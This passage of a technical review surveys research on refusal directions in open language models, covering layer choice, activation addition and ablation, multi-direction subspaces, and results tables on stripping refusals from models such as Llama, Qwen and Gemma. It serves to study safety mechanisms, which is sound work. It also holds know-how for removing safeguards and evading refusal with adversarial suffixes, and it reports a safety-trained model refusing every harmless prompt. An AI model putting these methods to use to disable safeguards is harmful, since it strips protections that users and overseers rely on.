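The 13 models belong to only five families. The average relative depth of the effective layer is 0.63 for Qwen, 0.62 for Yi, 0.53 for Gemma, 0.45 for Llama 2 and 0.34 for Llama 3. The two fine-tuned families have the deepest effective layers, but a random ordering of the five families would rank those two deepest one time in ten.

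Besides their training label, Qwen and Yi share a chat template and a typical refusal opening, whereas the other three families each have their own template and tend to open with "I cannot". Training label, template and wording all vary together in this sample, so it can't show which of them matters.

The Llama 2 models share a developer and a label, but the relative depth of their directions ranges from 0.26 at 70B to 0.65 at 13B. This spread of 0.39 is larger than the 0.18 gap between the two group averages. The direction in Llama 2 13B lies deeper than in five of the six fine-tuned models. Much of the gap between the groups comes from the three models with 80 layers. Qwen 72B has the deepest direction of all the models, and Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the two shallowest. Without these three, the averages are 0.59 and 0.50, and the gap halves.

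The selection rule also affects which layer is chosen. It rejects the last fifth of the layers, so the latest layer it can choose in an 80-layer model is layer 63. Qwen 72B's direction comes from layer 62, and a later layer might have been chosen if the rule had allowed it. The rule also rejects any direction with a KL divergence of 0.1 or more. Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B are close to this limit, and better candidates may have been just over it.

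The refusal score that ranks the candidates depends on each family's refusal tokens, but a willing reply can start with the same token as a refusal. For example, the edited Llama 3 70B began its reply about the flat Earth with "I'm happy to help!", which starts with the same "I" as "I cannot". If a family's willing replies often start this way, the score overstates how much refusal is left, and the selection rule may pick a different layer because of the family's wording.

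Some of the variation may be noise. Qwen 72B has 64 permitted layers and five template tokens, so the rule compares 320 candidates on 32 harmful prompts. Neighbouring layers probably score almost alike, so a different set of prompts could have shifted the selected layer by several layers. Arditi and colleagues say their method for extracting the direction is probably not optimal and relies on several heuristics.

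### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful and then turn that recognition into a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B and found that these two steps show up at different tokens.

Deleting the chat template's post-instruction tokens, so that the model had to start its reply straight after the last word of the request, reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3. The requests had not changed, so part of the tendency to refuse must form while the model reads those tokens, and that part was largest in Llama 3.

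Next, they compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template. At each layer they took the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refused, $\mu_{\text{refused}}$, and for harmless prompts that it answered, $\mu_{\text{answered}}$. They then placed any other activation $h$ by its cosine similarity to the two averages:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered}}).$$

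A positive value means that $h$ lies closer to the refused harmful prompts. Ordinary prompts can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. The researchers therefore looked at harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused, such as a question to Llama 3 about the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company.

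At the last token of the request, the exceptions mostly clustered by content, so harmful prompts that the model answered were grouped with other harmful prompts. At the last token of the template, the exceptions clustered by the model's behaviour, so the wrongly refused question about employment would be grouped with the refused harmful prompts.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1. Adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show how their effects differ. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests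 tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so this direction seems to push the model towards a negative reply without changing its judgement of the request.

The harmfulness direction also depends more on the subject than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions of the other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. The similarity among refusal directions may be why a direction from one set of harmful prompts can suppress refusals on many other subjects.

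Attention carries information from the request to the template. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads, the separate units within attention layers, that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token. These heads normally attend to the request. When an adversarial suffix, a string optimised to prevent refusal, was appended, the heads attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along the refusal direction. The activations at the last token then looked much like those for harmless prompts. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect. The analysis covers only one model and one adversarial suffix, but it fits the sequence that Zhao and colleagues describe.

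The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last template token, so training on answers that open with a refusal phrase acts most directly on the activations there. Labunets found in OLMo 2 1B that the activation changes caused by training on the first token of refusals account for the resulting refusal direction.

These findings suggest that the best position varies partly because the difference-in-means can mix harmfulness with refusal, and which one dominates could depend on the token. In the Llama 3 models the direction comes from the token immediately after the request, close to where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness most clearly. In Llama 2 and Qwen it comes from the last template token, where they found refusal. The direction in Llama 3 may therefore contain more harmfulness than the one in Llama 2, but this is a conjecture, since their main comparison covers only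 the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

The stages also occur at different depths in different models. At the last template token, a strong refusal signal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 needs more layers to reach a decision because it is less capable, though they did not test this. The table above fits their finding only loosely. The direction is slightly later in Llama 2 7B than in Llama 3 8B, but it is later still in Qwen 7B, which is from an older generation than Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study what individual layers contribute and that their results may not hold for models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

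### Why the layer matters more for adding than for erasing

Ablation acts at every layer, so the source layer determines which direction researchers erase but not where they erase it. If the directions at neighbouring layers are nearly parallel, choosing one over another makes little difference. Activation addition acts at a single layer, so the choice of layer determines the vector's direction and length and where researchers add it.

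Suppose that a researcher adds the vector $r$ at layer $l$, and let $\Delta_j$ be the resulting change in what layer $j$ writes to the residual stream. On entry to a later layer $k$, the component along the direction is

$$\hat r^{\top}x^{(k)\prime} = \hat r^{\top}x^{(k)} + \lVert r\rVert + \sum_{j=l}^{k-1}\hat r^{\top}\Delta_j.$$

The last term depends on how the layers in between respond. The sum is negative and the push shrinks if they write against the direction, while the push grows if they write along it. When the direction is ablated at every layer, the corresponding component is zero whatever the layers write, because the next ablation removes it.

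If a researcher adds a direction at an early layer, many later layers can counteract it. At a late layer, the components that would have turned it into a refusal may already have run. The direction's length $\lVert r\rVert$ also changes from layer to layer, so the same formula steers strongly at one layer and weakly at another. Young (2026) cites evidence that later layers can partly compensate for a removed component, an effect known as self-repair, but he did not measure it in his own models.

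In steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the best layer depended on both the model and the direction. In Llama 3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of harmless requests. Adding the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where the model refused all of them. The harmfulness direction also worked best at layer 9 in Llama 2, but at around layer 13 in Qwen2. In both Llama 2 and Qwen2, it caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The researchers speculate that the harmfulness signal influences whether a model refuses, but is sometimes not enough by itself to cause a refusal.

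This helps explain the odd score of Llama 3 70B, where adding the direction barely produced refusals. Layer 25 was the best permitted layer for ablating refusal, but another layer could have been much better for inducing it. The same applies to the low scores of Qwen and Yi. The scores in the table measure addition at a layer chosen for ablation, so each model's best available score is at least as high.

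The point of measurement within a layer may also matter. Young (2026) cites a study that compared a direction measured in a layer's own output, before that output is added to the residual stream, with one measured in the stream after the addition. At the same strength, only the direction from the layer's output controlled refusal.

### One direction everywhere or one for each layer

An independent replication on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, posted on an online forum in 2026, tested how much the choice of source layer affects ablation. Its author computed the difference-in-means at every layer, using 297 harmful prompts that the model refused and 297 harmless ones. All measurements were taken at the marker that closes the user's turn. Ablation at one layer at a time flipped the most refusals at layer 12, the layer that Arditi and colleagues had chosen for the earlier Llama 3 8B.

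The author then compared three ways of erasing refusal throughout the model, on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

| What the author erased | Harmful prompts answered | Average refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at all layers | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, with layer 12 left alone | 98% | −0.96 |

The author counted refusals by keyword. The few refusals counted in the first two rows were actually answers containing a listed word, such as "cannot" in a reply about waste disposal, so the true figure for both rows is 100%. By this measure, it doesn't matter which layers the directions come from.

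Layer 12's direction suppressed refusal more thoroughly than the per-layer directions, even though the counts of answered prompts are the same. Its refusal score of −3.67 corresponds to a probability of about 2.5% that the reply opens with a refusal token, while the per-layer directions' score of −0.98 corresponds to about 27%. The counts match because the model always picked the most probable token, and an opening with a probability of 27% is usually less likely than some other opening. If the model had sampled its tokens according to their probabilities, it might have refused more often with the per-layer directions.

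One possible explanation is that the directions from early and late layers mostly concern vocabulary, so erasing them leaves some of layer 12's direction in the residual stream.

Leaving layer 12 out of the edit made no difference, but this doesn't establish the author's conclusion that refusal is redundant across layers. The edit still erased the directions of layers 11 and 13, which probably point almost the same way as layer 12's. Whatever layer 12 wrote along its own direction would therefore mostly have disappeared one layer later. We would expect the same result whether many layers produce refusal independently or one signal passes through all of them.

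Adding the direction at layer 12 was also effective, making the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless requests. Before the edit, it refused none after false keyword matches were discounted. Scaling the direction to unit length and multiplying it by 20 made the model repeat "prohibited" on every prompt. So the edit can fail even at a good layer if the strength is wrong. The replication covers one model and did not test whether the edits harmed the model's other abilities.

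### When training moves the layer

The best layer can also change during training. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked one copy of Mistral 7B through ordinary SFT and another through R2D2, an adversarial safety training method from *HarmBench*. R2D2 trains the model to refuse a pool of harmful prompts, some of which it updates with GCG attacks as training proceeds. The SFT copy was trained on UltraChat, the dataset used in Zephyr's SFT stage, so its training did not target refusal.

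At five points in each run, the researchers looked for the direction that best controlled refusal. Their method resembles Arditi and colleagues' and has the same limits on KL divergence and late layers. But they ranked candidates with a score modelled on *COSMIC*, which uses activations rather than a response's opening words, so they didn't have to choose refusal tokens for each model family.

Under R2D2, the best direction stayed in a late layer up to step 100 and then moved to an early layer. Lan and colleagues found that the effective rank, which is 1 when all the candidate vectors lie on one line and rises as they spread out, stayed near 1.24. Young (2026) cites the study as a case in which safety training moved refusal without spreading it over more dimensions.

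The table compares the two copies at the same points. The attack column gives the share of GCG attacks that succeeded, using the same pre-generated attack texts at every point. The refusal column gives the share of prompts refused on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The reference point for each copy is the earliest step at which it refused reliably, which was step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for SFT.

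| Training step | R2D2: attacks succeeding | R2D2: safe prompts refused | SFT: attacks succeeding | SFT: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0% | 100.0% | 64.0% | 28.4% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

While the direction remained in a late layer, the R2D2 copy resisted every attack because it refused everything, including all the safe prompts. When the direction moved to an early layer, the model gave useful answers again, and attacks also began to succeed again. New GCG attacks generated against the later versions succeeded 41.5% of the time at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500. An early layer was therefore not a sign of a safer model in this run.

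The SFT copy further weakens the link to adversarial training, since its best direction also moved to an earlier layer, and did so sooner than under R2D2. More than half of the attacks on the SFT copy succeeded throughout. Its directions also rotated more than those in the R2D2 copy, which suggests that how much the direction changes does not determine how robust the model becomes.

This result comes from one base model and one random seed. Lan and colleagues also caution against comparing geometry scores between the two runs, because each run used its own set of candidates. Their direction behaved differently from an ordinary refusal direction, too. In late R2D2 versions, removing it at the selected layer made the model refuse more, including on safe prompts, so the signal that moved to the early layer may differ from the one Arditi and colleagues erase.

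The shift still complicates comparisons between versions of a model. If researchers find the best layer in one version and reuse it after further training, the direction they measure there may no longer control refusal. The edit would then fail, and the retrained model would appear more resistant than it is.

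## Whether some models need several directions

Choosing a better layer or token fixes some weak ablation results, but in a few models, each single direction that one researcher tried left most refusals in place. The researcher's notes, *Refusal Structure Across Models*, cover the same test on seven chat models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The researcher computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer, erased one direction at a time while the model ran, and had another language model score the replies for compliance. The table gives each model's score with its best direction.

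| Model | Best compliance score | Author's verdict on whether one direction is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | About 96% | Yes |
| Qwen 1.8B | About 90% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | About 90% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 80% | Yes |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | About 39% | Partly |
| Llama 3.2 1B | About 21% | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | About 15% | No |

The author concludes that some models concentrate refusal in one direction, while others spread it over a low-rank subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few directions.

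These results are informal. The score is an average over 100 harmful prompts, with each reply rated 0, 0.5 or 1, so 15% does not mean the model answered 15 prompts. The author warns against reading much into small differences, but the gap between 15% and 80% is too large to be scoring noise.

The method could explain part of the gap. The author measured every direction at the last token before the reply, but in Arditi and colleagues' study, the best direction for both Llama 3 models came from four tokens earlier. In Llama 3.1 8B, the author's score was 80% with the direction from layer 9, 34% with layer 10, 57% with layer 11 and 30% with layer 12. The forum replication used the earlier token, and the same model answered nearly every harmful prompt, although the replication used different prompts and counted refusals by keyword. The last token may also be a poor place to measure the Llama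 3.2 models if they resemble Llama 3 in this respect. The notes include no test at the earlier token.

The author argues for a subspace mainly by comparing the directions from different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions from about layer 15 onwards are nearly parallel. In Llama 3.2 1B, each layer's direction resembles only those of its neighbours. But a single direction that turns a little from layer to layer would produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not show that refusal takes up several dimensions at any one layer. Erasing the directions of four neighbouring layers together raised Llama 3.2 1B's score from 21% to 36%, which still left most of its refusals.

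The author suggests that training choices or scale made the Llama 3.2 models different, but does not describe how Meta trained them or how Microsoft trained Phi-3, so the notes give no basis for linking the results to a training method.

*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) also found this weakness in Llama 3.2 3B. After standard ablation, applied only at the last layer, 86% of the model's replies to harmful requests still opened with a refusal. A corrected version of the direction, still a single one, raised the attack success rate from 10% to 57%. A poor result from one direction can therefore mean that the direction was poorly estimated.

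### Three different claims

Researchers who say that refusal involves "more than one direction" may be making any of three claims:

- **Several exist.** More than one direction in the model reduces refusal when erased or causes it when added.
- **Several are independent.** Erasing one of them does not change how strongly the others appear in the model's activations.
- **Several are necessary.** No single direction removes most refusals, but erasing several together does.

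Even if a model's refusals depend on two independent signals, a researcher may not need to erase both. If the model refuses only when both signals are present, erasing either one is enough to stop it refusing. The researcher has to erase both only if each signal can trigger a refusal by itself.

Young (2026) makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, this does not show that several directions must be removed to eliminate it. He adds that each extra direction removed takes away some of the model's capacity. He also cites work on Llama 3 8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller perpendicular ones, such as a direction for role-play, only modified it.

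### Concept cones

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes refusal directions as filling a cone. Take a few perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and mix them in any amounts that are not negative:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

Combining two vectors in non-negative amounts gives a quarter of a plane, and combining three gives one corner of a three-dimensional space. The amounts can't be negative because a negative amount would push against refusal. The researchers call the result a concept cone if every direction in it controls refusal. This means that adding the direction makes refusal more likely as the strength rises, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. The researchers found the directions by optimisation, starting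 from random vectors instead of averages over prompts.

They tested seven models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3 8B, and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 1.5B to 14B. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. From each cone they drew 256 random directions and ablated them one at a time. As they added dimensions, more of these directions worked badly, and this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen2.5 models.

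This is good evidence that several refusal directions exist, but it is also evidence against needing several to remove refusal, since many worked when ablated alone. In the same study, ablating the ordinary difference-in-means direction succeeded on 53% to 80% of JailbreakBench prompts, depending on the model. The single best optimised direction came within 2.3 points of the difference-in-means result in every model. Optimisation mostly reduced side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it cut the loss in score from ablation by about 40% on average.

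The cone's directions may also be less varied than they look. The researchers generated the target answers for the optimisation by ablating the difference-in-means direction, so they trained every direction in the cone to reproduce the effect of that one direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

One experiment tested whether different directions in the cone help with different prompts. For each prompt, the researchers sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful one. For comparison, they used a single direction and sampled several replies from the model. Varying the direction did better with only a few samples, but the advantage disappeared with many.

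#### Perpendicular does not mean independent

If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, erasing $v$ from an activation leaves its component along $r$ unchanged. But later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, so they may write more or less along $r$. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

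They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass if, at every layer $l$,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big),$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation when $\mu$ has been ablated in all layers so far. The researchers searched for directions that came close to passing this test against the difference-in-means and against every direction they had already found. They found several. Each new one removed less refusal than those before it, though still far more than a random direction.

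The independent directions also seem to matter in ordinary use, since text alone can suppress one of them. The researchers used GCG to search for suffixes that did this, and the suffixes succeeded on 36% of harmful prompts, about as often as ablating the direction did.

The study comes closest to testing whether several directions are necessary when it ablates the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Success rose with each added direction but exceeded that of the single difference-in-means direction only with four or more. Ablating several weaker directions can therefore work slightly better than ablating one strong one, but the strong one alone had already removed most refusals. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not improve results.

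### Families of similar directions

The directions in a cone's basis are perpendicular by design. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that this requirement may discard useful directions, and look for several that resemble one another. They fit a self-organising map to the model's activations on harmful prompts. This algorithm spreads a small grid of points over the data so that neighbouring points on the grid cover neighbouring regions. Subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from each point gives one direction per region. A map with only one point settles near the harmful mean, so difference-in-means is the simplest case of the method.

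They tested eight models on 159 HarmBench requests, kept each model's default system prompt, and judged the responses with HarmBench's classifier. The table shows the attack success rate after ablating one direction, estimated by averaging or by the cone study's optimisation, and after ablating several directions from the map.

| Model | One direction, averaged | One direction, optimised | Two from the map | Best of two to seven from the map |
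|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B RR | 5.0% | 1.3% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

Mistral 7B RR is a version of Mistral 7B trained with a defence called representation rerouting, which diverts the model's activations when it begins to produce harmful text.

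Several directions beat one in every row, but the size of the gain depends on how good the single direction was. In Gemma 2 9B, several directions gain 57 points over the averaged direction but less than 5 over the optimised one, so a single optimised direction is nearly enough for that model.

The Llama 3 8B result has a similar weakness. Piras and colleagues got 15% with one averaged direction, far below the 80% that the cone study measured for the same model on JailbreakBench with a different judge. They took their activations at the last token, whereas the cone study followed Arditi and colleagues in choosing among all the post-instruction tokens. So the two studies that ablated throughout the model and found a single direction weakest in Llama 3 or Llama 3.2 had both measured that direction at the last token. This could explain part of the shortfall, but nobody has tested it in these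 models by changing only the token.

Llama 2 7B is a stronger case for needing several directions, because both types of single direction failed and seven directions reached 59%. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce even the partial success that Arditi and colleagues reported for one direction. But when Arditi and colleagues left out the system prompt, one direction worked on most requests. If Llama 2 needs several directions, it needs them mainly when its system prompt is present.

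Other differences in set-up make the table hard to compare with earlier results. Before any edit, Qwen 7B answered 43% of the requests in this study but only 7% in the results of Arditi and colleagues. Piras and colleagues also put unequal effort into the methods they compared. They chose their combinations from 16 candidate directions after hundreds of trials on separate prompts, but did no such search for the averaged direction. They do not report the best single direction among the 16, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from searching and how much from using several directions.

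The directions from the map overlap, and many point roughly the same way as the difference-in-means direction, so the study supports the claim that several directions exist but not that they are independent. Its best evidence that several are necessary comes from Llama 2 with its system prompt and from the defended Mistral. Even using several directions, 41% of the requests to Llama 2 and 74% of those to Mistral did not get a successful answer.

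### Subspaces from a predictor's gradients

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) starts with a predictor that tells harmful prompts from harmless ones by their activations. The gradient of the predictor's output shows which small change to an activation would alter the prediction most. Winninger combines these gradients over many prompts and ranks the resulting directions by how strongly the prediction varies along them. The top few form the candidate refusal subspace. This method takes much less compute than optimising a cone, which matters for reasoning models because they write long chains of thought before answering.

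The tests cover four sizes of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, and Qwen2.5 7B, which does not reason at length. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that a language-model judge counted as successfully answered after edits to the weights.

| Model | Unedited | Difference-in-means | One gradient direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
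| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Editing a single direction works less well in larger Qwen3 models. Winninger concludes that large reasoning models encode refusal in several dimensions. Qwen3 8B fits this conclusion best, since editing five gradient directions instead of one raised success from 20% to 73%. Qwen3 14B does not fit it, because the model still refused or failed on 81% of requests with five directions. Those failures could be due to the number of directions, the choice of layers or the quality of the estimate.

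Winninger also checked whether the extra directions did more than add noise. Ablating up to ten random directions left refusals in Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. In Qwen3 1.7B, ablating random directions raised attack success from 22% to 45%, so some of that model's apparent refusal signal may just reflect how easily ablation disrupts it.

The leading direction still accounts for most of the effect, and ablating the other four without it was much less effective. When Winninger added each direction to Qwen3 8B to induce refusal, only the leading one worked as expected. The next one caused some refusals and then nonsense, while the remaining three had little or no effect. Arditi and colleagues looked for directions that both remove and induce refusal, and most of the subspace does not meet that standard.

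Two features of Winninger's design could have weakened the single-direction results. The harmless prompts match the harmful ones in topic and sentence structure, and Petrov found that such matching made ablation fail on another small Qwen model. Winninger also chose layers by how accurately the predictor classified prompts there. Zhao and colleagues showed that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, so the layer that best separates harmful from harmless prompts may not be the best one for removing refusal.

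Two other studies suggest that Qwen3 8B is easier to edit than Winninger found. Measured by phrase matching, Young's 2025 automated edit got answers from Qwen3 8B about ten times as often as Winninger's difference-in-means edit did. The narrow edit by Hadetskyi and colleagues removed many of Qwen3 8B's refusals but barely changed Qwen3 14B.

Winninger also ran the optimised cones on most of these models and ablated their directions together. Going from one cone direction to five raised success from 67% to 72% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 23% to 34% in Qwen3 8B. These gains are much smaller than those from the gradient directions, so the apparent benefit of adding directions depends on which method finds them. Winninger notes that changing the judge's instructions can change the score.

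### Eleven kinds of refusal, one effect

Models also refuse for different reasons, and each reason could have its own direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using prompts for 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety, policy or professional advice, such as requests for help with a crime. Four concern requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human. The last is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful.

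One study computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions formed one group, and the directions for incomplete requests or missing abilities formed another.

Yet steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The researchers built a test of 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, on which each unsteered model refused half of each type. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B raised its refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones. No direction made the model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The researchers describe refusal as a single control knob.

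The clearest exception is the direction for incomplete requests, which reached only 65% and 70% in Llama 3 8B and barely changed Qwen 7B. Otherwise, the directions mainly changed the style of the refusal. The direction for humanising requests made models stress that they were not human, while the one for incomplete requests made them briefly express confusion.

These figures come from strengths at which the models refused almost everything, so most directions were bound to look alike. Stronger evidence comes from lower strengths, where the researchers report that the two refusal rates also rose together, although the non-safety directions reached the ceiling slightly more slowly. But even a perfect match would be evidence only about adding directions, not erasing them. Many signals could each be enough to cause a refusal, in which case a researcher would have to erase several to stop it.

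#### What ablation adds

To test removal, the researchers ablated each direction and counted how many previously refused harmful prompts the model no longer refused. They also built one mixed direction from prompts of all 11 kinds.

| Source of the single direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best single kind of refusal | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
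| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Directions from one kind of refusal transferred poorly, but the mixed direction, which is also a single vector, removed most refusals in all three models. If refusal involved 11 separate mechanisms, erasing their average should not have worked so well, so the result suggests that the kinds of refusal share a large common component. It also shows that whether a single direction works can depend on the choice of prompts.

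The paper also reports that ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% on the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. That is hard to reconcile with the direction's flip rate of 1.8% in Gemma 2 9B, unless the two tests used very different mixes of prompts. The cone study got 79% success from one averaged direction in the same model. The discrepancy may come from how the direction was estimated, since the researchers generally used 32 prompts of each type, compared with more than a thousand in the cone study.

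#### What the sparse autoencoders add

The researchers then used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama to break the directions into features. For each kind of refusal, they picked the ten features that were active much more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average of these features reproduced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while random features had weaker and less regular effects. Refusal features also closely reproduced the original directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 0.97.

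A small core of features recurred across all 11 kinds, while many others were specific to one or a few, such as a feature for legal disclaimers. The 11 directions are therefore different mixtures of partly shared features, which would explain why they point different ways but have similar effects. The analysis covers only activations just before the reply begins, when refusal may already be determined, and leaves earlier tokens to future work.

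Over-refusal may be the exception and need several directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counted the components needed to account for 80% of the variation in a model's activations. The leading component accounted for more of the variation in refusals of harmful requests, while refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more components throughout the middle layers. One direction might therefore remove warranted refusals more easily than mistaken ones. But this measure does not show whether erasing those components changes behaviour.

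### Family, size or training

Model size does not consistently predict how many directions a model needs. In the informal notes, one direction removed far less refusal from the two Llama 3.2 models than from the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Winninger found the opposite in Qwen3, where one direction failed in the larger models. In the cone study, the difference-in-means direction's success rate in Qwen2.5 rose from 53% at 1.5B to 76% at 14B. The larger Qwen2.5 models also supported cones of more dimensions, so having room for more refusal directions did not make refusal harder to remove with one.

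Studies that only read refusal from activations don't find a strong effect of model size either. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared the best single direction with a probe, a simple predictor trained on the full activation, in Qwen models from 0.5B to 7B. The probe scored 0.06 to 0.12 higher at detecting refusal at every size. Both scores rose with size, but the gap was about the same at 0.5B (0.84 against 0.76) as at 7B (0.94 against 0.85). In SmolLM2 1.7B, a model from Hugging Face, the probe had no advantage. These results suggest that the pattern differs between model families, but better detection from the full activation doesn't show that removing refusal takes several edits.

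Model family still doesn't explain the differences well, because results can be opposite within a family and sometimes for the same model. One direction seemed to be enough for Llama 3.1 8B but not for Llama 3.2 3B. For Gemma 2 9B, estimates of what one direction can do range from 39% to 92% in Piras and colleagues' table alone. The model, prompts and judge were the same, so the spread comes from how they found the direction.

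Training has the most specific mechanism behind it, although the evidence comes from one small model. Labunets measured how spread out refusal is with the stable rank, which, like the effective rank that Lan and colleagues tracked, rises as vectors spread over more directions. Suppose that a fraction $f_k$ of the refusals in the training data open with token $k$. The stable rank of the training targets for that first token is then

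$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}.$$

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal opens with "I" and 4 if four openings are equally common. The rest of the network determines how much of this spread reaches the model's activations. On 60 refused prompts from each of several datasets, the stable rank of OLMo 2 1B's activation differences was only about 1 to 3.

The fine-tuning experiment in which varied openings weakened ablation fits this account. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, with between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared them at the point where each refused about 60% of the questions. The copies with more varied openings had a higher stable rank. He did not test whether ablating several directions would remove the remaining refusals, so the experiment shows that training can make ablating a single direction less effective, but not that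 ablating several would fix this.

Labunets also compared released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from successive stages of its training. Ablation removed less refusal after SFT than after DPO, although the stable rank was about the same. The spread of refusal therefore does not fully explain the results, even in this model. The stages also differed in their data, so the comparison does not show that DPO caused the difference.

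None of these findings explains the results for Llama 3.2 or Phi-3, the models that seemed to need several directions most. The cone study, Piras and colleagues, and Winninger all left out both families, so the only test of several directions on either is the informal one on Llama 3.2 1B. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* included Phi-3, but its prompts split too unevenly between refused and answered for the researchers to interpret the result. The multi-direction studies also tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, although Arditi and colleagues edited models of up to 72 billion with one direction.

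To show that a model needs several directions, researchers would have to search layers, tokens and prompt sets for the best single direction as thoroughly as they search for the best combination. They would also have to ablate an equal number of random directions as a control. This comparison on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B would show whether the two models really differ.

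## How architecture limits weight edits, and how older and newer releases compare

A weight edit can fail even when it uses the right direction. In post-norm models, which rescale a layer's output after the edited weights produce it, editing the weights removes less of the direction than ablating the activations does.

### How rescaling brings the direction back

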